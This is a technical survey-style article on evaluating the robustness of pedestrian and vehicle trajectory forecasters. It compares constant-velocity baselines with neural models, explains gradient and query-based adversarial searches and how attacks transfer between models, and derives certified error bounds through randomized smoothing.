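The two-point rule is the simplest form of the constant-velocity model, and it scores well on clean input. On ETH/UCY, Schöller and colleagues measured an average FDE of 0.83 m for it, compared with 0.91 m for RED and 0.94 m for SR-LSTM, two neural forecasters of the time. They also noted that the rule is "sensitive to measurement noise" because it does no filtering.

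Later tests on the same recordings give the same ranking. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) allowed each model one forecast per person. Constant velocity had an FDE of 1.14 m, and the best of five learned models, Trajectron++, had 1.16 m. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.15 m for constant velocity, 1.26 m for linear regression and 3.67 m for constant acceleration. Schöller and colleagues probably got a lower figure, 0.83 m, because they kept some tracks with as few as two future positions, and a final position that comes sooner is easier to predict.

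The result doesn't carry over to all pedestrian data. On the pedestrians in Argoverse 2, *Snapshot* (2024) reports an FDE of 1.67 m for constant velocity and 1.36 m for its own network. Constant velocity had the highest error of the models compared. On the interacting pedestrians of TrajNet++, Kothari and colleagues measured 1.69 m for a Kalman filter, which ignores neighbours, and mostly between 1.2 and 1.3 m for learned forecasters. Uhlemann and colleagues suspect that much of constant velocity's success on ETH/UCY comes from people who stand still, for whom the learned models tend to predict movement.

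The two-point rule can have the lower error on clean tracks and still have the higher worst-case error. A linear forecaster's worst-case error exceeds its nominal error by the same $R\lVert w \rVert$ on every track, so the average rises by that amount too. For constant velocity at R = 0.1 m, the nominal 1.15 m becomes 2.92 m. If the linear regression in *TrajEvo* is a straight line fitted to the eight observed positions, a baseline that Uhlemann and colleagues describe, its $\lVert w \rVert$ is 2.42 and its error rises from 1.26 m to 1.50 m. The regression is then 1.42 m better than constant velocity in the worst case, although it is 11 cm worse on clean tracks.

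Neural forecasters may share some of the two-point rule's weakness. Schöller and colleagues computed how strongly each observed displacement influences the output of two networks. The latest displacement accounted for 68% of the total influence in one and 80% in the other. These shares don't show how much the output moves when the input changes, but the attack on EqMotion gives a rough idea. It raised the FDE by 0.61 m with changes of at most 0.1 m, and a linear forecaster would need $\lVert w \rVert$ = 6.1 to respond as strongly. That is about three times the value for the line fit and a third of that for the two-point rule, and a stronger attack could only increase the estimate.

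### Distance from the truth or from the clean forecast

The definition above measures the distance from the true position. An evaluator can instead measure how far the forecast moves from the one for the unaltered track:

$$S = \max_{\lVert r \rVert \le R} \lVert f(x + r) - f(x) \rVert$$

*TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) formally defines both versions for pedestrian forecasters. A forecaster has "label robustness" at a given track if its error against the truth stays below a chosen limit for every allowed change to the track. It has "pure robustness" if its distance from the clean forecast stays below the limit for every such change. The paper uses ADE as the distance and limits the change to each coordinate separately, but the distinction is the same for FDE and a Euclidean ball.

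The triangle inequality links the two quantities:

$$\max(\text{nominal},\; S - \text{nominal}) \;\le\; \text{worst case} \;\le\; \text{nominal} + S$$

For the linear forecasters, the right-hand side is exact. With a nominal FDE of 0.5 m, the two-point rule has a worst case of 0.5 + 1.77 = 2.27 m. A network's forecast may be able to move in only some directions. If a forecast ends 0.5 m short of the truth and the allowed changes can only push it forward, by up to 1 m, the error never exceeds 0.5 m, even though S is 1 m.

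The shift S needs no recorded future, so a car can in principle compute a bound on it while driving. But a forecaster can score well on S by ignoring its input. A forecaster that predicts everyone will stay where they are has $\lVert w \rVert$ = 1, so with R = 0.1 m its forecast shifts by only 10 cm. Yet that forecast is wrong by 6 m for a pedestrian who walks at 0.5 m per step. Measuring distance from the truth reveals this error, so an evaluator who reports S should report the nominal error next to it.

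### Averages over steps and over tracks

The worst-case ADE involves a maximum and an average over time, and their order matters. A single altered track has to produce the errors at all 12 steps, so the correct order is to average first and then maximise. Many proofs work step by step instead: they bound the error at each step separately and then average the bounds. Each step may then have its own worst input, so the result can only be equal or larger:

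$$\max_{r} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t(r) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{r} e_t(r),$$

where $e_t(r)$ is the error at step $t$ under the change $r$.

Suppose a two-step forecast has errors of 2.0 and 0.4 m under one altered track, 0.4 and 2.0 m under another, and smaller errors under all the rest. The worst-case ADE is 1.2 m, but the average of the per-step maxima is 2.0 m, which no input produces. For the two-point rule and a steady walker, the two figures both round to 0.99 m and differ by about a millimetre, because nearly the same change is the worst one at every step. The certified ADE of Bahari and colleagues uses the farthest point within the bounds at each step, so, like the average of the per-step maxima, it can exceed the worst-case ADE but is still a valid upper bound on it.

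Bounding the two coordinates separately has a similar effect. Under the two-point rule, noise can move the end point by 1.77 m along x or along y, but not by that much along both at once. The corner of a box with these limits is 1.41 times as far from the clean forecast as the farthest altered forecast.

The usual procedure finds the worst case for each track and reports the mean over the test set. For a network, this mean can hide a rare large error, just as it can on clean tracks. With ten tracks, a mean worst case of 1.8 m could arise because all ten forecasts can be off by 1.8 m, or because nine can be off by 1.1 m and the tenth by 8.1 m. For a linear forecaster, the mean loses no information about sensitivity, because every track's error rises by the same amount. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) gives the corresponding formula for squared errors.

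Counting the worst-case errors above a threshold, which is the worst-case version of the miss rate, reveals such cases. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues attacked vehicle forecasters by changing each position by up to 1 m, within limits on speed and acceleration. The attacks raised prediction error by about 150% on average. They also report that 62.2% of the attacks moved the forecast by more than half a lane width, about 1.85 m, which they consider enough to change the car's driving decisions. The average increase alone does not show that share. If there are enough test tracks, an evaluator can also report a high percentile of the worst-case errors. The single largest error is less useful for comparisons because it tends to grow with the size of the test set.

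### Why a large network leaves only bounds

A formula gives the worst case for the linear forecasters because their slope is the same everywhere, but a neural network's slope varies with its input. In a network built from ReLU units, each unit outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs, so the network acts as a different linear forecaster for each on-off pattern of its units. One of the networks that Schöller and colleagues tested has only 90 hidden units, yet it allows up to $2^{90}$, or about $10^{27}$, patterns. Many of these never occur, and a small ball contains only some of the rest, but an exact method has to account for every pattern in the ball.

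Trying inputs on a grid doesn't help. Ten values for each of 18 coordinates give $10^{18}$ inputs, which would take about 32,000 years to check at a million forecasts per second, and the inputs between the grid points would still be unchecked.

No shortcut is likely to work for every network. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any constant factor is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly for all networks unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Under a stronger but also standard assumption, checking the linear pieces one by one is essentially the best general method, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Computing the largest slope, called the Lipschitz constant, is also hard. According to *Convex Networks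 Remain Hard to Certify* (2026), it is hard even for certain networks whose output is a convex function of the input.

These theorems concern the hardest networks rather than typical ones, so an exact solver may well finish on a small trained network with a small radius. But current forecasters are large, many use operations other than ReLU, and some produce random outputs. *TrajPAC* names size and randomness as the obstacles to conventional verification. Scale remains a central concern across the verification field, whose annual competition compares tools by how large a problem they can handle and how fast (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

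An evaluator therefore has to bound the worst case from below and above. The two-point rule is a useful example because its exact worst case is known. For a steady walker and R = 0.1 m, an evaluator who doesn't know the formula for it could start with random changes to the input. A random change of length 0.1 m typically moves the end point by about 0.5 m, and the largest shift among a thousand such changes is typically about 1.4 m. That largest shift is a lower bound, and a search that follows the forecaster's slope would find a larger one. For an upper bound, neither of the last two positions can move by more than 0.1 m, so the end point can't move by more than 13 × 0.1 + 12 × 0.1 = 2.5 m. This bound is valid but too high, because the two positions share a single budget and can't both move by the full 0.1 m.

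The true worst case, 1.77 m, lies between the 1.4 m error found by the search and the 2.5 m upper bound from the proof. The gap between these bounds comes from both a weak search and a loose proof, and without the exact answer nobody can tell how much each contributes. The bounds may still be enough for a decision. If the largest acceptable error is 1 m, the forecaster fails because the search found a larger one. If it is 3 m, the forecaster passes because the upper bound is smaller. If it is 2 m, the bounds are not enough to decide, and a better search or a tighter proof is needed.

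The same reasoning applies to counts over a test set. Suppose a search pushes the error above 2 m on 120 of 1,000 tracks, and a proof rules this out on another 700. The worst-case miss rate is then between 12% and 30%, and more computing time would be useful on the 180 undecided tracks.

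## Searching for inputs that make the forecast fail

The largest error found by trying a thousand random changes to the two-point rule's input is typically well below the worst case of 1.77 m. An evaluator can get closer by using each result to choose the next change. Researchers call this kind of search an adversarial attack, even when the evaluator cares only about sensor noise and nobody is trying to deceive the car.

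### Following the gradient

For a neural forecaster, standard software can compute the gradient of the error, which gives the rate at which the error changes with each input coordinate. Projected gradient ascent uses this gradient in a loop. It changes the input by a small step in the direction in which the error rises fastest and, if the result lies outside the perturbation set, moves it back to the nearest point inside. With a Euclidean budget R, one round is

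$$r' = r + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla e(r)}{\lVert \nabla e(r)\rVert}, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = r' \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{R}{\lVert r' \rVert}\right),$$

where $e(r)$ is the error under the change $r$ and $\alpha$ is the step length. Papers usually call the method projected gradient descent, or PGD, because they minimise the negative of the error.

For the two-point rule, again with a steady walker and R = 0.1 m, the search might start from a random change that moves the last position 3 cm forward and the one before it 2 cm to the left. This puts the end point 0.46 m off. With steps of 5 cm, the error rises to 1.34 m, then 1.74 m, then 1.75 m, so three steps find a larger error than a thousand random changes. Starting at the recorded track would fail here, because the forecast is perfect there and the error has no gradient to follow.

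A network's slope varies with its input, so the search may climb to a local peak in the error and stop there. For example, nudging the input to the left might send the forecast 3 m into the road, while a search that starts on the other side finds only a 1 m error. Restarting the search from many random points reduces this risk. If one start in five leads to the highest peak, a single start misses it 80% of the time, ten starts miss it 11% of the time, and twenty miss it about 1% of the time.

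The way a search enforces its limits also affects what it finds. Zhang and colleagues' 2022 attack on vehicle forecasters shrinks the whole change until it meets every limit. If one position has moved twice as far as allowed, the attack halves the change to every position, including those already within the limit. Schumann and colleagues' study of realistic attacks instead adds a penalty that grows without bound as a position approaches its limit. This tends to keep the search away from the edge of the perturbation set, where the worst input often lies.

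### Searching with queries alone

Some forecasters contain steps that have no gradient, and a supplier may give access only to a model's outputs. The evaluator can then only submit tracks and look at the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues handle this case with particle swarm optimisation. Ten candidate changes to the track move through the perturbation set for up to 100 rounds. Each is drawn towards its own best position so far and the best position reached by any candidate.

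On Apolloscape, a collection of urban traffic recordings, this search produced errors about as large as those from the gradient search, probably because the input is small. Six observed positions have only 12 coordinates, and limits on speed and acceleration further restrict their values.

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses even less information, only whether the error exceeds a chosen threshold. Its search starts from a randomly altered track whose error exceeds the threshold and works back towards the recorded track. It alternates sideways steps, which keep the distance to the recorded track about the same, with steps that reduce it, and accepts a step only if the error stays above the threshold. In one example, the mean squared change to the track fell from 9.48 to 1.20 after 24 queries and to 0.29 after 2,007.

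The main experiments used 100 scenes per dataset and 1,000 queries per scene:

| Forecaster | Dataset | Threshold | Clean ADE | Attacked ADE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip++ | nuScenes | 7.5 m | 4.34 m | 8.27 m | 1.9 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 7.5 m | 3.84 m | 8.15 m | 2.1 |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 7.5 m | 1.99 m | 4.05 m | 2.0 |
| Grip++ | Apolloscape | 3.5 m | 1.66 m | 4.68 m | 2.8 |
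| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 3.5 m | 1.00 m | 4.23 m | 4.2 |

Most attacked errors lie just above the threshold because the search does not aim for larger errors. A higher threshold would have given higher ratios, so the factors of 1.9 to 4.2 are poor estimates of the worst case. With the map, the average stayed far below 7.5 m, so the search must have failed in many scenes. The search instead measures how small a change can cause an error of a given size. If it finds a 7.5 m error at a distance of 0.5 m from the recorded track, no valid proof can certify an error bound below 7.5 m for R = 0.5 m.

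### How a weak search shows

An attacked error is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, because the search may miss inputs that cause larger errors. If the forecaster's outputs are random, the track with the largest measured error among, say, 1,000 candidates may rank first partly by chance, so the evaluator should measure the error on that track again with fresh random draws.

The simplest way to check a search is to allow it more steps. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* does this for three driving policies, networks that predict a test car's own path from 97 numbers describing its motion, the lane and nearby road users. The car, an Audi Q8, ran them live at three crossings in Ingolstadt without acting on their output. The final displacement error (FDE) on unaltered inputs was below 0.1 m throughout. One gradient step raised it to between 1.9 and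 3.0 m, and ten smaller steps, under the same limit on the change to the input, raised it to between 5.3 and 8.0 m.

The one-step search therefore found at most 37% of the error that the longer search found in the same setting. It also showed little difference between models, with eight of its nine FDEs between 1.89 and 1.93 m. With ten steps, a transformer had a lower FDE than a plain network at the second crossing (5.36 against 7.99 m) but a higher one at the first (6.80 against 5.30 m). The test stopped at ten steps, so the errors may not have levelled off. They are also not comparable with errors from position noise, because the search could change every input number by up to 0.05, whatever its unit. That is 5 cm for a position, but a change of 0.05 inverse metres in a lane's curvature would turn a straight lane into a bend with a 20 m radius.

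Taking more steps in a gradient search doesn't help if the gradient points the wrong way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine published defences against adversarial inputs and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or too extreme to use. These defences stopped gradient searches without removing the inputs that caused failure.

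Many forecasters draw a random code for each future they predict, and Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* that this sampling unintentionally obscures the gradient. During the search, they use the most likely code instead, so the same input always gives the same forecast. The evaluator can then test the altered track on the forecaster with random sampling switched back on.

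*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists signs that a search can rely on a model's gradient. Multi-step searches should beat single-step ones, gradient searches should beat those that only query the model, and a search with no limit on the size of the input change should always succeed. The last test is easy to adapt to forecasting. If the input may move by 50 m and the search still can't produce a 10 m forecast error, something is probably wrong with the search.

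Some published results contain contradictions that show the search was weak. The worst-case error can't fall as the limit on displacement grows or lie below the clean error, but the errors reported in the smoothing study by Schumann and colleagues do both. One smoothed version of the forecaster ADAPT has an attacked ADE of 1.558 m with a 0.5 m limit but 1.428 m with a 1 m limit. Another has a clean ADE of 6.576 m and an attacked ADE of 5.716 m. These contradictions can be removed by carrying the largest error found so far, including the clean error, forward to every larger limit, which gives attacked ADEs of at least 1.558 and 6.576 m.

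### Which forecasters failed under attack

Attack-based evaluation of vehicle forecasters began with Zhang and colleagues, who tested three models on three datasets. The most accurate model on clean inputs was not the most accurate under attack. On Apolloscape, Trajectron++ had a clean ADE of 1.31 m and FQA had 2.37 m, but attacks raised these errors to 7.11 m and 5.64 m. The order also reversed on highway recordings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FQA is less vulnerable because it relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones have little effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two-point rule ignores all earlier positions and is still extremely sensitive.

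These attacks could move each position by up to 1 m, and they raised the ADE on Apolloscape by 239% on average. With a limit of 0.2 m, a fifth as large, the ADE still rose by 86%, more than a third as much. Sustaining the effect is harder, and the average increase dropped to 142% when one altered track had to worsen every forecast made over 3 s. That can still be enough to cause a dangerous reaction. In one scene, a car driving straight ahead was forecast to change lanes, and a planner that relied on the forecast would have braked at 12 m/s².

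The smoothing study by Schumann and colleagues gives the sharpest reversal. It uses rounD, where a vehicle enters a roundabout in front of another, and L-GAP, a driving-simulator dataset in which a vehicle turns left across oncoming traffic. The search changes acceleration and steering and keeps the altered positions within a set distance of the recorded ones. The ADEs in metres, before any smoothing, were:

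| Forecaster and dataset | Clean | 0.25 m limit | 0.5 m limit | 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |

On rounD, shifts of up to 0.25 m multiplied Trajectron++'s error by 43 and raised ADAPT's by 22%. But on L-GAP, Trajectron++ was the better model both with and without an attack, so its design alone does not explain its fragility on rounD. The training data may explain part of the difference, because the L-GAP models were also trained on the much more varied nuScenes recordings.

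The *STEP* benchmark supports this explanation. Schumann and colleagues tested four forecasters on rounD there, scoring the best of six futures over 6 s. They built the attacks against versions trained only on rounD. These are the ADEs of those versions in metres:

| Forecaster | Clean | Attack built for ADAPT, 0.25 m | Attack built for the model itself, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.735 | 1.821 | 2.319 |
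| AutoBot | 1.646 | 14.478 | 14.494 |
| Wayformer | 1.359 | 10.206 | 10.228 |
| FJMP | 2.022 | 12.598 | not possible |

At 1 m, ADAPT's error rose by 34%, while AutoBot's reached 8.8 times its clean value and Wayformer's 7.5 times. When trained on Argoverse 2 instead, AutoBot and Wayformer had lower errors under attack, 9.3 and 8.3 m, but their clean errors on rounD were two to three times as high. Varied training data may have made them more stable, but the attacks were also built for other versions of the models and may have worked less well on these.

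The errors in the table depend little on the attack. AutoBot's error is almost the same under a 0.25 m change built for ADAPT as under a 1 m change built for AutoBot. A search that exploits one network's gradient shouldn't produce this pattern. The cause may be smoothing, which all the altered tracks share because the procedure recomputes each one from accelerations and steering. A network trained on raw rounD tracks may fail on any track treated this way.

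An evaluator can test this by passing the recorded track through the same procedure with the change set to zero. If AutoBot's error is already 14 m, the problem is how the network responds to processed tracks. The attacked error would still be a valid lower bound, provided the processed track is in the perturbation set, but it would be misleading to say that a deliberate 0.25 m shift caused the failure.

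### Smoothed forecasters under attack

Schumann and colleagues also attacked smoothed versions of Trajectron++ and ADAPT, which average the forecasts for 20 noisy copies of the input. They added the noise either to the positions or to acceleration and steering, and on rounD they also tried training the models with it. A selection of the rounD results shows how much the choice matters:

| Forecaster and noise | Clean ADE | ADE at 0.25 m | ADE at 1 m |
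|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, none | 0.116 m | 4.989 m | 6.335 m |
| Position noise, σ = 0.25 m | 0.341 m | 1.405 m | 2.708 m |
| Acceleration and steering noise, σ = 1 m | 0.793 m | 10.604 m | 10.088 m |
| Acceleration and steering noise, σ = 0.25 m, also in training | 0.376 m | 0.487 m | 1.104 m |
| ADAPT, none | 0.537 m | 0.655 m | 0.747 m |
| Position noise, σ = 0.25 m | 1.504 m | 1.582 m | 1.644 m |
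| Acceleration and steering noise, σ = 0.25 m | 0.494 m | 0.541 m | 0.569 m |

(For acceleration and steering, σ is the position noise to which the added noise roughly corresponds.)

The best smoothing setting for Trajectron++ cut its attacked error by 90%, while the worst more than doubled it. For ADAPT, position noise more than doubled the error under even the smallest attack, because it nearly tripled the clean error. The study concludes that smoothing consistently improves robustness, because each forecaster has one setting that lowered its attacked error on both datasets at every limit. But smoothing raised the attacked error in 35 of the 72 comparisons without retraining. Retraining with noise helped Trajectron++ in all 18 comparisons on rounD and hurt ADAPT in 17 of 18. An evaluator therefore has to choose the setting for each model, using tracks outside the final test.

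Even the improvements are uncertain, because smoothing adds randomness that can mask gradients. A lower attacked error may therefore mean a more stable forecaster or a less effective search. All the cases in this study where the attacked error falls below the clean one involve smoothed forecasters, which suggests that the search was less effective on them. Using more noise samples per gradient step and comparing the results with a query-only search would help separate the two explanations, but only a proof can rule out that a better search would find larger errors.

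### Are the inputs realistic?

The main objection to attacked errors is that no road user moves like the tracks a search finds. This objection is serious if the change to the input represents behaviour, but not if it represents measurement noise. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) criticise the limits Zhang and colleagues took from the datasets. The highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage, so a limit based on such data allows impossible driving.

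In their study of realistic attacks, Schumann and colleagues measured how much of the damage remains as the limits become stricter. They attacked Trajectron++ on L-GAP with a displacement limit of 0.9 m:

| What the search may change | ADE | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions | 4.045 m | 53 m/s² |
| Positions, within Zhang and colleagues' limits on motion | 3.073 m | 49 m/s² |
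| Acceleration and steering | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration and steering, with the future path also kept close to the recorded one | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

Most of the error that the position attack added thus depended on motion that no car could make. Tracks that a car could drive still raised the error ninefold, or about twofold if they also had to let the driver complete the recorded manoeuvre. In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues first reconstruct a dense, drivable track from nuScenes data, which supplies only two positions per second, and then alter the track's acceleration and steering. Their attack raised prediction error by more than 50%.

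The 0.250 m figure also underestimates the worst case. When Schumann and colleagues set the search to maximise FDE instead of ADE under the same limits, it found tracks with an average ADE of 0.581 m. The ADE search had therefore missed more than half of the available error, which is part of the reason realistic attacks look mild here. Its largest shift in each track averaged 0.15 m, compared with 0.46 m for the FDE search.

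Zhang and colleagues tried to detect altered tracks with a simple rule that flags any track whose acceleration varies a lot. It caught 88% of the attacks but also flagged 27% of normal tracks, since real drivers sometimes accelerate and brake just as unevenly. Smoothing every track before the forecast reduced the error on attacked tracks by only 13% and raised the error on normal tracks by 28%.

### Attacks that transfer between models

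A different reply to the objection is that the same altered track often misleads several forecasters, so the weakness can't be a quirk of one network. Zhang and colleagues built attacks for each of their three models and applied them to the other two. In about 90% of cases the error rose above its clean value. The effect was usually smaller, though. They divided the error on the new model by the error on the original one and averaged this ratio over six error measures:

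| Attack built for | Tested on FQA | Tested on GRIP++ | Tested on Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 100% | 43% | 17% |
| GRIP++ | 61% | 100% | 16% |
| Trajectron++ | 65% | 40% | 100% |

Trajectron++ was hard to mislead with attacks built for other models, but attacks built for it worked very well. Testing it only with attacks built for other models would have badly underestimated its worst-case error. ADAPT shows the same pattern in *STEP*, where 1 m attacks built for AutoBot and Wayformer raised its error by 3% and 5%, compared with 34% for attacks built for ADAPT itself.

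The near-identical errors of AutoBot, Wayformer and FJMP in *STEP* are weak evidence of perfect transfer, because the processing of the tracks may be the cause. A shared weakness means that someone who wants to deceive a car may not need access to its forecaster, but it does not show how often the harmful tracks occur on the road.

Transfer is also a useful check on the search. Wayformer's error was slightly higher under attacks built for ADAPT than under its own at all three limits, although an attack built for a model should do more damage to it than a borrowed one. Schumann and colleagues couldn't build an attack for FJMP because part of its software blocks gradients, but the tracks built for the other models raised its error from 2.0 to about 12.6 m. Testing an altered track on another forecaster takes one extra forecast, and the largest error found is a valid lower bound on that forecaster's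 worst-case error, whichever model the track was built for.

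## Computing a guaranteed bound by smoothing

An upper bound on the worst case needs a proof that covers the whole perturbation set. Randomized smoothing makes this possible by replacing the forecaster with a steadier one, which runs the original on many copies of the track, each with different random noise, and combines the outputs. Two nearby tracks have largely the same noisy copies, so their combined forecasts can't differ much, however erratic the original forecaster is.

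Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee of this kind for image classifiers. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, extended it to models that output numbers, such as the corner coordinates of a box around a detected object. Bahari and colleagues then applied both versions to pedestrian forecasters.

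### From noisy copies to a certified error

For one pedestrian, the procedure of Bahari and colleagues has six steps:

1. Make n copies of the observed track and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The experiments use n = 100 and σ between 0.08 and 0.4 m.
2. Pass each copy through a denoiser, a separate network that removes part of the noise.
3. Run the forecaster on each denoised copy, which gives 100 predicted paths.
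4. Take the median of the 100 values for each of the 24 predicted coordinates. These medians are the smoothed forecast.
5. For each coordinate, also read off the quantiles at the levels Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. These are the lower and upper bounds.
6. At each future step, the bounds on x and y form a box. Measure the distance from the true position to the farthest corner of that box.

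Suppose the forecasts for the noisy copies of a track have a median end point of (6.1, 0.2), in metres. With σ = 0.2 m and R = 0.1 m, the levels are Φ(−0.5) = 31% and Φ(0.5) = 69%. Let the corresponding quantiles be 5.7 and 6.6 m for x, and −0.3 and 0.9 m for y. If these quantiles are exact, no change of up to 0.1 m to the track can move the smoothed end point out of the box they bound. If the person ends up at (5.8, −0.2), the smoothed forecast has an FDE of 0.50 m. The certified FDE is 1.36 m, the distance from the true position to the farthest corner of the box, (6.6, 0.9).

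The bound half-diameter describes the size of the box without using the true position. Writing LB and UB for the lower and upper bounds at the last step, it is

$$\text{FBD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(\text{UB}_x - \text{LB}_x)^2 + (\text{UB}_y - \text{LB}_y)^2},$$

or 0.75 m in the example. ABD is the average of this quantity over all future steps. Bahari and colleagues also describe FBD as the distance from the forecast to the farthest point of the box, but the two agree only if the forecast lies in the middle. In the example, the farthest corner is 0.86 m from the forecast. A planner that draws a circle of radius FBD around the forecast would therefore miss part of the guaranteed region.

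### Why the quantiles bound the forecast

The proof starts from a yes-or-no event, such as "the forecast ends on the pavement", that occurs for a share p of the noisy copies of the recorded track. If the track changes by a total of R, this share can fall. Cohen and colleagues worked out the largest possible drop by finding the forecaster that produces it. Because Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, the event for this forecaster depends only on the part of the noise in the direction of the change.

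With σ = 0.2 m, R = 0.1 m and p = 69%, the worst forecaster produces the event exactly when that part of the noise is below 0.1 m, or half a standard deviation. Once the track itself has moved 0.1 m in the same direction, the noise has to be below zero to produce the event, and the probability of that is 50%. In general, the share after the change is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

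Chiang and colleagues applied this result to the event "the predicted coordinate is at most c", with c set to the 69% quantile. For the recorded track, at least 69% of the copies give a value of c or less. For any altered track within the radius, at least 50% still do, so the median for that track can't exceed c. The same argument with the directions reversed gives the lower bound.

The proof assumes nothing about the forecaster, so it covers models whose size, architecture or random outputs prevent exact verification. The number of input coordinates doesn't appear in the formula. Cohen and colleagues also showed that their radius can't be improved for classifiers if only the output probabilities under noise are known, because for any input change larger than this radius, some model with the same probabilities fails.

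A particular forecaster's output may still change much less than its bound allows. Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed object detector within the certified radius and lowered its recall, the share of objects it finds, by only 1.1%. They concluded that their bound was probably quite loose, although a weak attack would also produce a small drop.

The width of the box depends on how closely the forecasts from the noisy copies agree. Suppose that 60 of 100 copies give a forecast with a pedestrian on the pavement, at y = 0, and the other 40 give one with the pedestrian in the road, at y = 4 m. The median is 0, but the 69% quantile is 4 m, so the box reaches into the road. If 75 copies give the pavement forecast instead, the 69% quantile is 0 and the box stays on the pavement.

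Taking the median of each coordinate separately can also produce a path that the model didn't predict for any of the noisy copies. If the forecasts for three copies end at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (4, 4), because the person waits, walks on or crosses, the medians give (4, 0). Chiang and colleagues consider it an advantage that a median is always a value the model produced, but this holds for each coordinate and not necessarily for the pair. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) clusters the outputs for cases like this, where a forecaster predicts several distinct futures.

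### Bounds for the mean

Smoothing can also use the mean of the outputs, but the guarantee then requires every coordinate to have a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Let m be the position of the smoothed output within this range, from 0 at l to 1 at u. Then

$$l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(m) - \tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; \bar{f}(x+r) \;\le\; l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(m) + \tfrac{R}{\sigma}\right),$$

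where $\bar{f}$ is the mean-smoothed forecast. The formula is the one for event probabilities, stretched from the range 0 to 1 to the range l to u.

A forecaster's output has no natural limits, so Bahari and colleagues run the forecaster on all training tracks, record the smallest and largest value of each predicted coordinate, and clamp later predictions to that range. The guarantee therefore applies to the clamped forecaster, which can't predict that a runner will go farther than the largest distance it predicted on the training tracks.

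The bound is very wide. With a range of 20 m, σ = 0.2 m and R = 0.1 m, an output in the middle of the range has m = 0.5, and its bounds lie at 31% and 69% of the range, which is 3.83 m to either side. The width is the same for every forecaster with this mean, even one that always predicts the same point, because the formula uses only the mean. The bound must therefore cover a forecaster that outputs l for half of the noisy copies and u for the other half, and that forecaster's mean can move by 3.83 m.

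The width also depends on where the output lies. If the output is 1 m above the lower limit, the bounds are 0.32 m and 2.52 m above that limit, which puts them 2.2 m apart rather than 7.7 m. Chiang and colleagues noticed the same effect in images, where a mean-based bound is loosest for objects near the centre. Because the width is proportional to the range, a single training forecast far from the others widens the bound for every forecast.

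In the pedestrian tests, Bahari and colleagues got considerably smaller bounds from the median than from the mean for all four forecasters, and used the median from then on. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) continues work on the mean. It fixes how far a mean-smoothed output may move from its clean value and looks for the largest input radius that keeps the output within that distance. In the 20 m example, the older formula guarantees that a mid-range output stays within 1 m only for input changes of up to 2.5 cm, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

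### A check on forecasters with a known answer

The linear forecasters with exact worst cases show how much of the median bound is slack. If the forecast is a weighted sum of the observed positions, each predicted coordinate under noise has a Gaussian distribution centred on the clean forecast, with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The median is then the clean forecast itself, so smoothing leaves the forecaster unchanged. The quantile at level Φ(R/σ) lies R/σ standard deviations higher, at a distance of

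$$\frac{R}{\sigma}\cdot \sigma\lVert w\rVert = R\lVert w\rVert.$$

This is exactly the largest shift that a change of length R can cause in one coordinate, whatever the value of σ. But bounding x and y separately again puts the corner of the box √2 times as far away as the end point can really move:

| R = 0.1 m, steady walker | Last two positions | Line through nine positions |
|---|---|---|
| True largest shift of the end point | 1.77 m | 0.21 m |
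| Median bound, one coordinate | 1.77 m | 0.21 m |
| Median bound, corner of the box (FBD) | 2.50 m | 0.30 m |
| Mean bound, one coordinate, range 20 m, σ = 0.2 m | 3.83 m | 3.83 m |

The mean bound can't distinguish the two forecasters. The median bound ranks them correctly but overstates the shift by 41%. For the two-point rule, the corner is no better than the crude limit of 2.5 m found by letting each position move by the full 0.1 m.

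Averaging over steps does not remove this factor. For a steady walker, the two-point rule has a worst-case ADE of 0.99 m and an ABD of 1.40 m. For a neural forecaster, the gap may be larger or smaller, since the true region may fill the corners of the box or occupy only a thin strip of it.

### How many noisy copies a guarantee needs

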